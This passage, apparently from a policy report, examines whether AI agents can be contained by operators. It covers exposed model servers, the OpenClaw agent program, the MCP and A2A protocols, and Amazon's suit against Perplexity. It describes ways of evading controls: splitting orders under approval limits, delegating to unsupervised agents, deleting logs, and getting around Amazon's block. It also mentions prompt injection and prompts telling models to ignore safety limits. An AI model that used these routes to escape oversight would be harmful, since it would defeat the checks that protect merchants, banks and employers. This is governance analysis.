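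Companies could still act against many of the servers. By one classification, 32% were on the networks of the largest cloud companies, which can disable a customer's machine. Another 32% were on telecoms and home networks, where SentinelLABS notes that such controls often don't exist. The researchers could not classify between 16% and 19%, depending on the method, so for those there may be nobody to send a complaint to. An internet provider could disconnect a household, but it would have to know what the household's computer was doing.

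Nearly half of the servers advertised that their models could call tools. SentinelLABS considers this the most serious risk, because a stranger might get such a model to take actions as well as produce text. But a model can support tool calls without being connected to any tools, so the figure is weaker evidence of the number of agents. At least 201 servers used standard instructions that told the model to ignore its safety limits. That is a tiny share, but the researchers could see only the instructions that servers exposed.

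Most of these machines also ran small models. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, and the leading families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2, all well behind the frontier by 2026. The machines' owners can install better models without buying anything, as long as the new models fit in the same memory. SentinelLABS also concludes from the small number of families that nearly all of these servers depend on what a handful of laboratories choose to publish, even though nobody can switch off servers scattered over thousands of networks.

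The survey could find only servers that responded to requests from strangers, so it would miss a fraudster's laptop or the furniture maker's office workstation with Ollama set up as intended. People may also have an unsupervised copy of a model on their computers without knowing it, because AI agents were able to copy open weights onto poorly secured machines in tests reported in 2026.

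## OpenClaw: an agent program that works with any model

Few people can run Kimi K3 themselves, so most agents that need a large model still depend on a company to host it, but they don't have to depend on an agent platform. OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent program that runs on the user's computer and sends requests to whichever model the user chooses, closed or open-weight. No platform can suspend the agent, and the user can replace a model provider by changing one setting.

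### A program on the user's own computer

The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot, in November 2025 as a side project. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026), he wanted to see what would happen if a language model had lasting memory, tools and access to messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. He renamed it twice in January 2026, the first time because Anthropic complained that the name sounded too much like Claude. In February he joined OpenAI and announced that a foundation would take over the project.

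OpenClaw spread quickly. The Next Web cites an estimate of more than 135,000 running copies in early April. By May the code had over 360,000 stars (a kind of bookmark) on GitHub, making it the site's sixth most-starred project, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). Stars measure interest rather than use, but large companies have also adopted the program. Tencent built a business platform on it, and Xataka's *Hace un año instalé OpenClaw y he matado más agentes que Tamagotchis* lists products from Xiaomi and LG.

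*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems from the Forensic Analysis* (2026) describes the central part of OpenClaw as a "gateway" that connects a main agent to messaging apps, tools and a model. Suppose the furniture maker from the earlier sections installs OpenClaw on the office computer to buy timber.

1. The manager sends a WhatsApp message asking for €18,000 of oak by Friday.
2. The gateway adds the agent's instructions and notes to the message and sends everything to the chosen model.
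3. The model replies with an action, such as an email to a timber merchant.
4. The gateway carries out the action, using a login stored on the office computer, and sends the result to the model.
5. The gateway and the model repeat the last two steps until the order is complete.

The agent can also work without a message. By default, a "heartbeat" wakes it every 30 minutes to see whether anything needs doing.

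Nearly everything that distinguishes this agent from others is stored on the office computer. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) describes the memory as text files with a search index, which anyone can read without special software. Another text file, SOUL.md, holds the agent's character and the limits on its behaviour. The computer also stores passwords, keys and skills, which are scripts and written instructions for particular jobs. The model usually runs elsewhere, but a user with suitable hardware can run it locally through Ollama.

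### When a provider refuses service

OpenClaw has an adapter for each provider's interface, which keeps the rest of the program largely independent of the model (*AgentDecarbonizer*, 2026). *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) relied on this to compare two Claude models, one of OpenAI's GPT models and one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The researchers changed only the model field in the agents' settings and left their other files alone.

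If the model provider closes the furniture maker's account, the manager can enter an API key from another provider and choose a new model. The agent keeps its supplier list, email login, payment card and record of past orders. With a hosted agent, the firm would first have to copy these to another service.

OpenClaw can also switch models automatically if the user has set up a fallback list. According to OpenClaw's *Model failover*, the program first tries any other credentials the user has for the same provider, then moves to the next model on the list. If the provider reports that a model is missing or retired, OpenClaw goes straight to the list. A withdrawal like that of Fable 5 in June would probably trigger this switch, whereas GitLab's users had to pick another model by hand. But if the user has deliberately picked a different model for a conversation and it fails, OpenClaw reports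 the failure instead of switching.

These features mainly deal with outages and usage limits. When OpenAI formally refuses a request on cybersecurity grounds, OpenClaw can retry the same model under an OpenAI programme with special cyber access, but only if OpenAI has already granted the user's account that access. A user who is turned down can manually switch to another company's model.

According to *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), which examined OpenClaw's June code, the model can call a tool that changes which model handles the session, so the user may not need to make the change. However, the user can restrict each agent to a list of approved models, and the agent needs credentials for any new provider.

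An agent may lose some of its working material when it switches models. In the social network experiment, the agents could keep up to 200,000 tokens in view with Claude but only 128,000 with GPT 5.4. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also retains some of its reasoning between steps, which no other model can read, according to *Anthropic*, OpenClaw's guide to using Claude. Losing this material could set back a long programming job but would hardly matter for a timber order.

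### Anthropic's restriction of April 2026

In early 2026 many people ran OpenClaw on Claude through a flat-rate subscription. Anthropic ended this on 4 April. According to The Next Web, an agent that ran all day could use $1,000 to $5,000 of computing at Anthropic's pay-as-you-go prices, while a top subscription cost $200 a month. Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's own agent program, Claude Code, said the company had not built its subscriptions for such use.

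Anthropic's subscriptions still covered Claude Code. Steinberger accused Anthropic of copying OpenClaw's features and then locking out open source. Anthropic had a competitive reason to act, since Steinberger had just joined OpenAI, but the cost is enough to explain the decision.

Anthropic had raised the price of running Claude models in OpenClaw, but users could still do so if they paid for what they used, as Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reported. For some users, the new bill was 10 to 50 times the old one.

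There is little evidence of what they did next. Skeptiklog's *Anthropic Locked OpenClaw Out. Model Routing Became the Only Rational Response* (2026), which draws on Reddit threads, describes users spreading their requests over several providers. People who post about a price rise are more likely than others to have reacted to it, so the threads don't show how common this response was. Others tried to keep using their subscriptions. When Cherny seemed to say on X that they could reach Claude through its command-line program, OpenClaw added support for this, but then users' logins began to fail.

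OpenClaw's guide also lists subscription options from OpenAI, Qwen, MiniMax and Z.ai, so users could buy a similar plan from one of Anthropic's rivals.

In May, Anthropic announced that subscribers could use outside agent programs again, with a capped monthly credit, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third party agent usage on Claude subscriptions*. On 15 June it put that plan on hold. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) confirms that use of outside apps still counts towards ordinary subscription limits. The notice gives no reason, so it is unclear whether the company feared losing customers.

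### Which models OpenClaw agents use

No figures seem to cover all OpenClaw users. The best available data come from OpenRouter, which counts the tokens that OpenClaw agents send through its service. The table groups by developer the ten leading models in OpenRouter's *OpenClaw* data for early December 2026.

| Developer | Models in the top ten | Tokens in a month | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepFun | Step 5 Preview | 3.03 trillion | 29% |
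| DeepSeek | Four versions of V4 and V4.1 Flash | 2.91 trillion | 28% |
| MiniMax | M3.1 Flash | 1.41 trillion | 13% |
| Z.ai | GLM 5.3 and GLM 5.3 Flash | 0.69 trillion | 7% |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0.35 trillion | 3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Luna | 0.13 trillion | 1% |
| All others | | 1.99 trillion | 19% |

Chinese companies developed eight of the ten models, and no Claude model made the list. These rankings don't show that OpenClaw users have abandoned closed American models, because OpenRouter's count excludes anyone who connects OpenClaw directly to Anthropic or OpenAI, with a subscription or a key, and anyone who runs a model locally. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) puts OpenRouter's share of the world's tokens at only 1 to 2%. Counting tokens also gives more weight to people who run cheap models all day than to those who use an expensive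 one for a few difficult jobs.

The table also doesn't show the share of open-weight models. DeepSeek and Z.ai have published the weights of many of their models, but a model labelled "preview" may be available only as a service.

The data also give little evidence that Anthropic's April restriction drove users to Chinese models. Kimi K2.5 was already ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Flash among OpenClaw users in early February, according to *OpenClaw Platform Drives AI Model Usage to Record Highs* (James, 2026). By early May, OpenRouter listed GLM 5 Turbo and MiniMax M2.7 in the lead, with about 0.9 trillion tokens each over the previous month. Price probably mattered throughout. Dataconomy reported that a million input tokens cost $0.30 for MiniMax M2.5 and $5 for Claude Opus 4.6.

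Few users probably run a model on their own machine. Xataka's reviewer, who strongly favours agents on home computers, says hardware prices make local models difficult. Most OpenClaw agents therefore still send their requests to a company.

### Who can still stop an OpenClaw agent

OpenClaw's licence lets anyone copy and modify the code, so the OpenClaw Foundation can change the next version but can't withdraw copies that people already have.

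Model providers can close accounts, and some can enforce spending caps, but these controls no longer apply once the user changes provider. *Coding Agents in KVM* (Nagashima, 2026) recommends using such caps and giving agents only short-lived keys that the user can revoke. Nagashima's system installs several agent programs side by side, along with Ollama, partly to make it easier to change provider.

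A provider may also struggle to tell which program is calling it. When OpenClaw uses a Claude subscription token directly, its requests carry a Claude Code version number. If Anthropic rejects the number as too old, OpenClaw retries with the one given in the rejection. The failed logins in April suggest that Anthropic could still recognise at least some of this traffic.

ClawHub, the public registry of skills, could remove dangerous ones. According to *VeriGrey* (2026), anyone with a GitHub account can upload a skill, and the second most downloaded one lets agents find and add more skills on their own. Xataka reports that the firm Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or about one in eight. The project then started using VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to check skills. These checks protect users from malicious skills but do little to contain a malicious user, who can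 write a skill or copy one from elsewhere.

Messaging companies could block the account a user sends the agent instructions from, but OpenClaw also has its own apps for computers and phones. A bank could freeze the agent's card, which would stop purchases whichever model the agent used.

IT-Administrator's *OpenClaw Enterprise* reports that many IT departments ban such programs outright, according to the foundation itself, and that few organisations use agents that run continuously. In response, the foundation is working with Red Hat and Nvidia on OpenClaw Enterprise, a version with central controls and audits. The project began at OpenAI and is still at the pilot stage.

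In March 2026 Chinese authorities also moved to restrict the use of OpenClaw by state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, citing risks such as leaked data. Meanwhile, some local governments were promoting an industry around the program. Workplace bans can be effective because an employer controls its computers and staff, but they don't apply to a freelancer or a fraudster at home.

Ge examined OpenClaw's code as of 5 March 2026 and found four gaps in the controls available to a careful user.

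- The limits in SOUL.md are sentences that the model has to interpret. Someone can get around them with prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads.
- Skills declare their own permissions, and OpenClaw does not check whether they stay within them.
- A skill with access to the agent's workspace can reach the memory folder as well as the project it is working on.
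- A compromised agent can change or delete the activity log.

OpenClaw can run tools in an isolated container, but this was off by default in March and in version 2.0, released in August. Ge assessed the program against a set of safeguards Ge had designed, by reading the code rather than attacking a running agent. Xataka reports exposure in practice, with 42,000 copies reachable from the internet at one point and a flaw that let an attacker take over an installation with a single click.

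Ge's main remedy is a second model that compares each proposed action with the user's original request before the program carries it out. In tests on 1,081 actions, five such checkers caught 93 to 98.5% of the attacks that used injected instructions or poisoned documents. But if one action in a hundred were an attack, fewer than a quarter of the actions the best local checker blocked would be attacks. A user might soon switch off a checker that raised so many false alarms.

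The furniture maker could also switch it off because a manager wants four orders of €4,500. The manager can leave out the checker, rewrite SOUL.md and delete the log. Ge's safeguards protect users from their agents and from attackers, but they can't protect a bank or timber merchant from a user who controls the whole program.

### What OpenClaw does to the four conditions

The lack of a platform reduces coverage and control less than it might suggest, because a company still receives an OpenClaw agent's requests as long as the agent uses a hosted model. OpenClaw sends the agent's instructions with every request, so a provider that handles the whole task and keeps and searches its logs could see both the €5,000 limit and the four orders that avoid it. It would see much less if the user divided the work among several providers.

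The number of operators is harder to judge. Three developers account for 70% of the tokens in OpenRouter's data, but any host can serve a model whose weights are public.

OpenClaw most weakens the condition that a refused agent has no substitute, even if every user calls a closed model, because users can switch between Claude, GPT and Gemini by changing one setting. If Anthropic banned the furniture maker for splitting orders, the firm could switch to OpenAI, where it would be a new customer with no record of misconduct. To prevent this, providers would have to share the names of banned customers and check the identity of new ones, as banks do. Even if all the closed providers did so, the firm could turn to a company hosting DeepSeek or GLM.

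A supporter of operator-based containment could reply that these models are not equal substitutes. The complaints in April suggest that many users thought Claude was worth keeping, and the best open models still lag behind closed ones. A ban by every closed provider would therefore make an agent somewhat less capable, which could stop the fraudster's most difficult jobs for a while but would not stop a job like placing four timber orders.

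## MCP and A2A: what the protocols carry between platforms

An OpenClaw user can replace a model provider by changing one setting, but most agents also need outside tools and sometimes the help of other agents. Two open protocols cover these connections: the Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines how an agent finds and uses external tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) defines how one agent finds another and hands it a task. Anthropic created MCP in 2024 and Google launched A2A in April 2025, though neither company now runs its protocol alone.

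An agent that uses MCP or A2A stays on its own platform and sends requests or tasks to other companies, although people often describe these protocols as letting agents move between platforms. The platform can still watch and suspend the agent, but it sees little of what the other companies do with the work.

### One integration for each platform and tool

Suppose there are 10 agent platforms and 200 tools, such as a timber merchant's ordering system or a firm's accounts. Without a shared standard, connecting every platform to every tool takes 10 × 200 = 2,000 integrations. With MCP, each platform's developer builds one client and each tool's owner builds one server, for a total of 10 + 200 = 210 clients and servers.

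MCP saves new platforms the most work. Without a standard, an eleventh platform would need 200 integrations, or nearly eight years of work if each took an engineer two weeks. With MCP, it needs only one. A new platform with lax rules can therefore offer the same tools as its strict competitors almost immediately, so an agent refused by one platform can more easily find a substitute.

A2A does the same for connections between agents. Without a standard, connecting ten platforms to each other would take 45 integrations, one for each pair, while with A2A it takes ten implementations. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) describes the benefit as freedom to choose providers by cost or performance. That freedom also helps customers who want to leave a provider because it enforces a spending limit.

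The figure of 210 is the number of pieces of software, not the number of permissions. There are still 2,000 pairs of platform and tool, and a tool's owner can refuse any platform or user.

MCP is already widely used. The project's release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. The number of users is much smaller because automated systems often download the same kit repeatedly. A better sign of actual use is a statement in the announcement from Honeycomb, a software-monitoring company, that agents now make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries.

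### An MCP exchange

Suppose the timber merchant from the earlier examples runs an MCP server, a program that lets agents use its ordering system. The furniture maker's agent program includes an MCP client. Under the current version of the protocol, dated 28 July 2026, an order could go as follows.

1. The client connects by sending a request to the server. It can first ask which versions and features the server supports, and every server must be able to answer.
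2. If the merchant requires a login, its server refuses the request and tells the client where to find its authorisation server, the service that checks users and issues access tokens. The client opens a browser window, the manager logs in and approves, and the client receives a token to send with each later request.
3. The client asks for a list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description and the inputs it needs. One tool might check stock and another might place an order.
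4. The model picks a tool, and the client sends the tool's name with the inputs, such as the type of wood, the amount and the delivery date. The server returns a result, an error that the model can try to correct, or a request for something more, such as a confirmation.

In earlier versions of MCP, the client and server began with a handshake and could keep a session open. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July version removed both, and every request now carries the details the server needs. To keep a half-finished order, a merchant's server can give the agent a reference number, which the model must include in its next call.

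The authorisation step gives the merchant fairly precise control. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the client to specify which server a token is for and servers to reject tokens meant for another server. A token can also be limited to certain actions. If the manager has allowed the agent to look up prices but not to order, the server can refuse the order and identify the missing permission, and the client can then ask the manager for it.

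Authorisation is optional in MCP, so a server may accept requests from anyone. Its login procedure also isn't meant for servers on the same computer as the agent, which get their passwords or keys from the computer's settings.

Human approval is weaker still. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call and that programs show a confirmation prompt, but this is advice to client developers. The merchant's server receives the same message whether or not anyone saw a prompt, and a user who controls the agent program can remove the prompt.

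The client should also give its name with each request, but it can give any name. Where the merchant requires a login, a newer method provides better evidence. The client identifies itself with a web address, and the authorisation server fetches a description of the program from there. This links the program to a web domain, which anyone can buy for a few euros, but doesn't identify the person using it.

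### An A2A exchange

The furniture maker now needs a lorry to collect the oak, and a haulier has its own agent. Ghumare's developer guide, *A2A v1.0* (2026), explains how the first stable version of the protocol handles such a job.

1. The haulier publishes an Agent Card, a file at a standard address on its website. The card lists what the agent can do, where to reach it and what login it requires.
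2. The furniture maker's agent reads the card and sends a message asking for a collection on Thursday.
3. The haulier's agent opens a task, gives it an ID and reports that the work has begun. For a simple question, it can answer without opening a task.
4. The furniture maker's agent follows the work by asking for the task's status at intervals or by keeping a connection open for live updates. It can also supply a web address to which the haulier's agent sends notices.
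5. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. A completed task can return an "artifact", such as a booking confirmation.

The haulier's agent can also pause a task, marking it "input required" if it needs an answer, such as the height of the warehouse door, or "authorisation required" if it needs a login or a person's approval.

The haulier's agent doesn't have to reveal its model, memory, tools or plan. This lets the haulier keep its pricing rules from customers. It also means that the furniture maker's platform can't tell from the exchange whether the agent uses a closed or an open model, or whose computers it runs on.

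The furniture maker's agent can ask the haulier's agent to cancel, but the lorry may already have left, and the A2A specification doesn't guarantee that the cancellation will succeed.

One job often uses both protocols. The haulier's agent receives the task through A2A and may then use MCP to reach the haulier's booking system and a map service.

### What moves and what stays

The word "moving" can refer to three different events, and only two of them involve the protocols.

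| Event | What crosses to another company | What makes it possible | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent calls an outside tool | A request, and then a result | MCP | The agent's platform and the tool's owner |
| An agent hands over a task | A description of the job, messages and a result | A2A | The agent's platform and the other agent's owner |
| A user exports an agent and restarts it elsewhere | Instructions, memory and possibly credentials | Copied files or an export format | The old platform, if it holds the only copy, and the new host |

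Exporting an agent is easy when the user already has the files, as OpenClaw's users do. Users of a hosted agent can take only what the platform lets them export or what they can copy by hand.

A few formats exist for this purpose. Letta, an agent software company, released Agent File in April 2025. It packs an agent's instructions, memory, tool definitions and model settings into one file, and leaves out passwords and keys. Later that year Oracle published the Open Agent Specification, which describes an agent's design so that different programs can run it. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now looks after MCP and A2A, listed five projects in August 2026, and none was a format for exporting a whole agent with its memory.

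Credentials are the hardest part of an agent to move to another platform, because another company can cancel them. MCP's access tokens work for whoever holds them, so a user could copy one to a new computer with the rest of the agent. The token would stop working when it expired or the authorisation server revoked it. Suspending an agent therefore has more effect if the platform also held the agent's logins, because the user would have to reconnect every account.

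The common description is still partly true. If the furniture maker's agent were restarted on a new platform, it would have the same tools there and could call them in the same way. MCP makes it easier to start again elsewhere, but it doesn't move the agent, which has to be done by the user or through an export format.

### Handing a task to an agent outside the platform

Open protocols and open weights combine in delegation. Suppose the furniture maker's assistant runs on a supervised platform with the €5,000 approval limit from the earlier example. The manager is away again, and an employee has heard of a buying agent that never asks for approval. A small company runs this agent with an open-weight model on a rented server.

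The employee tells the assistant to give the job to the buying agent. The assistant reads the buying agent's card and sends the request through A2A. The buying agent finds a merchant, orders €18,000 of oak and returns a confirmation. It doesn't need to split the order, because the platform's €5,000 limit doesn't apply to an agent running elsewhere.

| Party | What it can see | What it can block |
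|---|---|---|
| The assistant's platform | The request, the task's status and the confirmation | The request before it leaves, and later contact with the buying agent |
| The company that owns the buying agent | The whole job, including the order and payment | Any task it chooses to refuse |
| The cloud company that rents out the server | Who pays for the server and how much computing it uses | The whole server |
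| The employee | The status, the confirmation and any questions the buying agent asks | The job, before asking for it, and sometimes the payment |
| The timber merchant and the bank | An order and a payment | The order and the payment |

The platform has its best chance to enforce the limit before the request leaves, because it knows the limit and, in this case, can read the sum. But a rule attached only to the platform's own payment tool would not apply, because sending a message isn't a payment. The platform would have to count money that other agents spend on the user's behalf. Even then, the employee could write "order the same oak as last month", and the platform would need to know what last month's order had cost.

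After that, the platform depends on what the buying agent reports. The platform can ask the buying agent to cancel, though the request may come too late. It can also stop all its customers from contacting the buying agent's address, but the agent's owner could then publish the same agent at a new one.

The payment step may be hidden from the platform too. If the buying agent doesn't have the firm's card, it can pause the task and mark it "authorisation required". Ghumare explains that the user should then supply the credentials through a separate channel that the buying agent controls, because every agent in a chain could read credentials sent in the messages. This is sensible protection against theft, but it means the platform sees the pause and not the employee entering the card number. As a precaution, the platform could check with the manager when a task pauses this way.

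The cloud company could stop everything by switching off the server, but nothing in its billing records would give it a reason to.

Using an open model makes little difference to this order. If the buying agent used Claude or GPT, the model provider would receive the request too, but it wouldn't know about the furniture maker's limit. Using an open model matters more when the work is harmful, because there is no model provider to refuse it.

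An unsupervised agent can also delegate to supervised ones. The fraudster who wants to invent a timber supplier could run an open-weight agent at home and have it hire stronger agents on supervised platforms for the difficult parts. One might build the company's website and another design an invoice template. Each platform's operator would see a harmless job, and only the fraudster's own agent would have the whole plan.

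This would weaken the protection the capability lag provides, since an open model that can't do a 16-hour job alone might be able to coordinate it. How much it would help is uncertain. The coordinating agent still has to divide the job sensibly and notice when the pieces don't fit, and a weaker model may fail at that. It also has to pay the agents it hires, which leaves a trail.

### Where companies could add controls

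Supporters of operator-based containment can point out that the protocols also create new places where someone can refuse an agent or record its actions.

| Control point | Who runs it | What it can do | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation server | A tool's owner, or an identity company working for it | Refuse or revoke access to that owner's tools | Use of tools that require no login or belong to someone else |
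| Registry | Whoever compiles the catalogue | Leave out or remove an agent or tool | Contact with an address the user already has |
| Gateway | The company whose network or platform the agent uses | Block calls that pass through it | Agents that run elsewhere |
| Signed Agent Card | The card's publisher signs it and the other side checks it | Reveal a forged or altered card | Dishonest agents with a valid signature, and unsigned cards that a client accepts |
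| Logs | Each company, for its own part | Help investigators trace a task | Steps at companies that keep no logs or won't share them |

Authorisation servers offer the firmest control because an agent can't log in without one, but there are many of them. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes a typical set-up in which one client deals with several MCP servers, each of which may use a different authorisation server. If the timber merchant revokes the agent's access, the haulier's server won't be notified.

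Control is more concentrated inside companies. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*, MCP servers can connect to business identity systems such as Microsoft's Entra or Okta. An employer that uses one of these systems for all its staff could cut an agent off from every connected tool at once. The employee in the example would then lose access to the firm's accounts, but a fraudster at home has no employer who could cut off their agent.

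Under the July version of MCP, requests sent over the web must carry the tool's name in a separate label, which a gateway can read without opening the rest of the message. A tool's owner can also mark particular inputs to be copied into such labels. If the timber merchant marked the order value this way, the furniture maker's gateway could block any order above €5,000. Four orders of €4,500 would still pass unless the gateway added them up, and the buying agent's order would never reach the gateway.

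Registries are less developed. Ghumare notes that A2A has no standard registry, so each company must find or build its own catalogue. The MCP project launched a public registry of servers as a preview in September 2025. The registry's maintainers can remove malicious entries, which makes a server harder to find but doesn't disconnect it.

Signed cards help protect against an attacker who copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address, so that tasks go to the attacker instead. A card can also contain hidden instructions aimed at the model that reads it. A signature shows that nobody has altered the card since the holder of a particular key signed it. The client must still decide whether to trust that key's owner, since the buying agent could also have a valid signature. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* notes that signing is optional.

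Logs are difficult to combine. Ghumare notes that a single request may pass through an A2A connection, an agent and a gateway before it reaches an MCP server, and that each layer logs its part separately. A2A gives every task an ID, and the July version of MCP documents a shared way to pass a tracing number from one request to the next. Investigators could use these identifiers to reconstruct the oak order if the buying agent's owner had kept them and agreed to hand them over.

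A platform could combine several of these controls. It might let its assistants send tasks only to agents whose cards carry a known company's signature, and only if that company agrees to keep logs and apply the same spending limits. The platform's assistants could then no longer reach the buying agent. The approved agents would form something close to the "agentic walled gardens" that Rothschild and colleagues describe, even though they all used A2A, an open protocol.

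### Who governs the protocols

Accounts of who runs A2A differ because the project has moved twice. Google launched it in April 2025 and that June gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects. A2A joined the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August 2026, according to that foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). The Linux Foundation hosts the Agentic AI Foundation, so sources that name either one can be right, but those that still name Google are out of date.

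Anthropic contributed MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation when it formed on 9 December 2025. The foundation announced the contribution together with projects from Block and OpenAI. By August 2026 the foundation had more than 250 members, up from fewer than 40 at the start, and Axios lists Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI among its main backers.

Small groups make the technical decisions for both protocols. MCP has lead maintainers and a wider group of core maintainers. A2A has a technical steering committee. A charter from before the August move let certain companies each appoint one employee as a voting member. It also called for a permanent way of choosing members 18 months after the project began, which would be around December 2026.

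These groups can change a protocol, but they have no practical way to stop a company from using it. Developers don't have to join the foundation, register or get permission. A2A's code is available under the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives everyone a permanent right to copy and change it, although a company that sues over patents in the code can lose the patent rights the licence grants. If the foundation removed a company from its membership or refused to list its tools, that company's agents would keep working.

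A new version could cause more disruption. The first stable version of A2A broke software written for the previous one, and developers had to update it. But the foundation publishes each new version for everyone, so an unwelcome company could update its software too.

Companies outside the reach of the protocols' American creators already use them. Huawei has been on a US trade blacklist since 2019. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the company has made A2A the standard way for its phone assistant, Celia, to hand tasks to agents inside other apps. Tencent's WeChat is working with Huawei and other phone makers so users can ask an assistant to send a message or start a call. Alibaba added MCP to its cloud platform for building agents in April 2025.

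The foundation has an interest in showing wide adoption, and it gives no figures for how many people use the Huawei features. Its account is still good evidence that a major company outside the United States can build on A2A. The US government could order American companies to refuse connections from Huawei's agents, as it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June, but it can't take back a published specification.

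Celia still depends on operators, though. Huawei controls the assistant and the phone's operating system, and Tencent controls WeChat. The foundation says the WeChat feature requires "dual authorization". Either company could block a task, and both answer to Beijing. In this case, open protocols have left the phone maker and the app maker in charge of their own products. They have also made it easier for operators in different countries, with different rules, to offer agents that can work together, which makes it harder for a few operators to agree on a boundary.

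The protocols' maintainers have one form of influence, the default settings in the official software kits. Most developers use these kits and probably keep the defaults. If the kits refused unsigned Agent Cards by default, many ordinary agents would start to check signatures without their owners doing anything. MCP's maintainers have already tightened its security rules this way. Clients must now check the issuer of an authorisation response whenever the response names one, and a later version should require authorisation servers to name it.

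A default like this would affect careless developers more than dishonest ones. The fraudster could delete the check from a copy of the kit, and the owner of the buying agent could sign its card and carry on as before. The foundation's members compete with one another, and some would lose customers if signing became difficult. The rule would be most effective when the fraudster's software has to deal with a merchant or bank that requires a signature, because the merchant or bank runs its own copy of the check.

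## Refusal by the other side: Amazon's suit against Perplexity and agent registration

No model provider or platform can cut off an agent that runs an open-weight model on its owner's laptop. But shops, banks and websites can turn away any agent, whatever model it runs, provided they can recognise it and stop it from returning in disguise. Amazon has spent more than a year trying to keep out a shopping agent made by Perplexity, an AI start-up.

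### How Perplexity's agent shopped

Perplexity released its Comet browser in 2025. Comet runs on the user's computer, much like Google Chrome, and adds an optional agent called the Assistant. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, described how it works in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026).

1. The user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon.
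2. The browser loads the page from Amazon, and the Assistant takes a screenshot of it.
3. The Assistant sends the screenshot to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step.
4. The Assistant carries out the instructions in the user's browser, where it can log in to the user's account and place an order.

Perplexity says that passwords stay on the user's computer (Insurance Journal, 2025). This is technically plausible. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a post by a former Mozilla engineer, explains that the browser can log in without showing the password to the model. An agent that shares the user's passwords and cookies (small files that let a site recognise a returning visitor) is "basically the user" as far as the shop can tell.

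Amazon had found an earlier Perplexity product easier to stop. According to *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer, Perplexity was placing customers' orders in November 2024 through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself. Amazon objected, and Perplexity agreed to stop. Because Perplexity held those accounts, Amazon knew whom to complain to and which accounts to close. Comet instead places orders through shoppers' own accounts.

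Amazon noticed Comet in its store in early August 2025 and asked Perplexity to identify the agent. Browsers send each site a "user-agent string", a line of text that names the program, and Comet was sending Chrome's. On 19 August Amazon put up a technical barrier, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon says that within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version that got around it. The two companies still dispute whether Perplexity deliberately changed the string to avoid the barrier.

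### Amazon's claims and the rulings

Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. Under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information, and caused losses of at least $5,000 in a year. The losses Amazon claimed included the hours its staff had spent detecting and blocking Comet.

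Amazon's best precedent was a 2016 case that Facebook won against Power Ventures. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises the case as holding that a platform can revoke another company's access even if users have willingly shared their logins with that company.

Amazon also claimed that Comet harmed its customers. Kaba cited reports that attackers could hijack the agent through prompt injection and complained that Comet might miss the best price or delivery option. For example, it didn't offer to add an item to a delivery already on its way.

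Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a shopper's address at checkout. It argued that its own computers never entered Amazon's systems and that the software had no intentions apart from the user's. Outside court, it said Amazon sued to protect its advertising, which agents "don't have eyeballs" to see, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

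In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney barred Comet's agent from Amazon's store while the case continued, though she had indicated that the decision was close. Perplexity appealed, and the appeals court put her order on hold before it took effect (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)).

On 4 August three appeals judges threw out the order. They reasoned that the hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or company, and that the Assistant is a tool. They therefore had to decide who had used it to access Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers received screenshots and sent instructions, but only the user's browser communicated with Amazon, so the judges concluded that the user had accessed them.

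Two further points supported this reading. The law is mainly criminal, so courts resolve real ambiguities in the defendant's favour, and Amazon's interpretation could have exposed its own customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had also worried that Amazon's interpretation would discourage journalists and researchers who use automated tools (Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026)).

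The judges distinguished the Facebook case on the narrow ground that the earlier court had assumed Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers and had discussed only whether it had permission. They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Only one of the security risks in its expert's statement involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

Shops keep some power to refuse agents even though Perplexity won. The judges limited their decision to the facts before them and left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. The ruling does not require Amazon to let agents in or forbid it to block them. In a footnote, the judges said Amazon could still regulate access through the terms its users accept. But those terms are an agreement with customers, so enforcing them may mean closing a paying customer's account.

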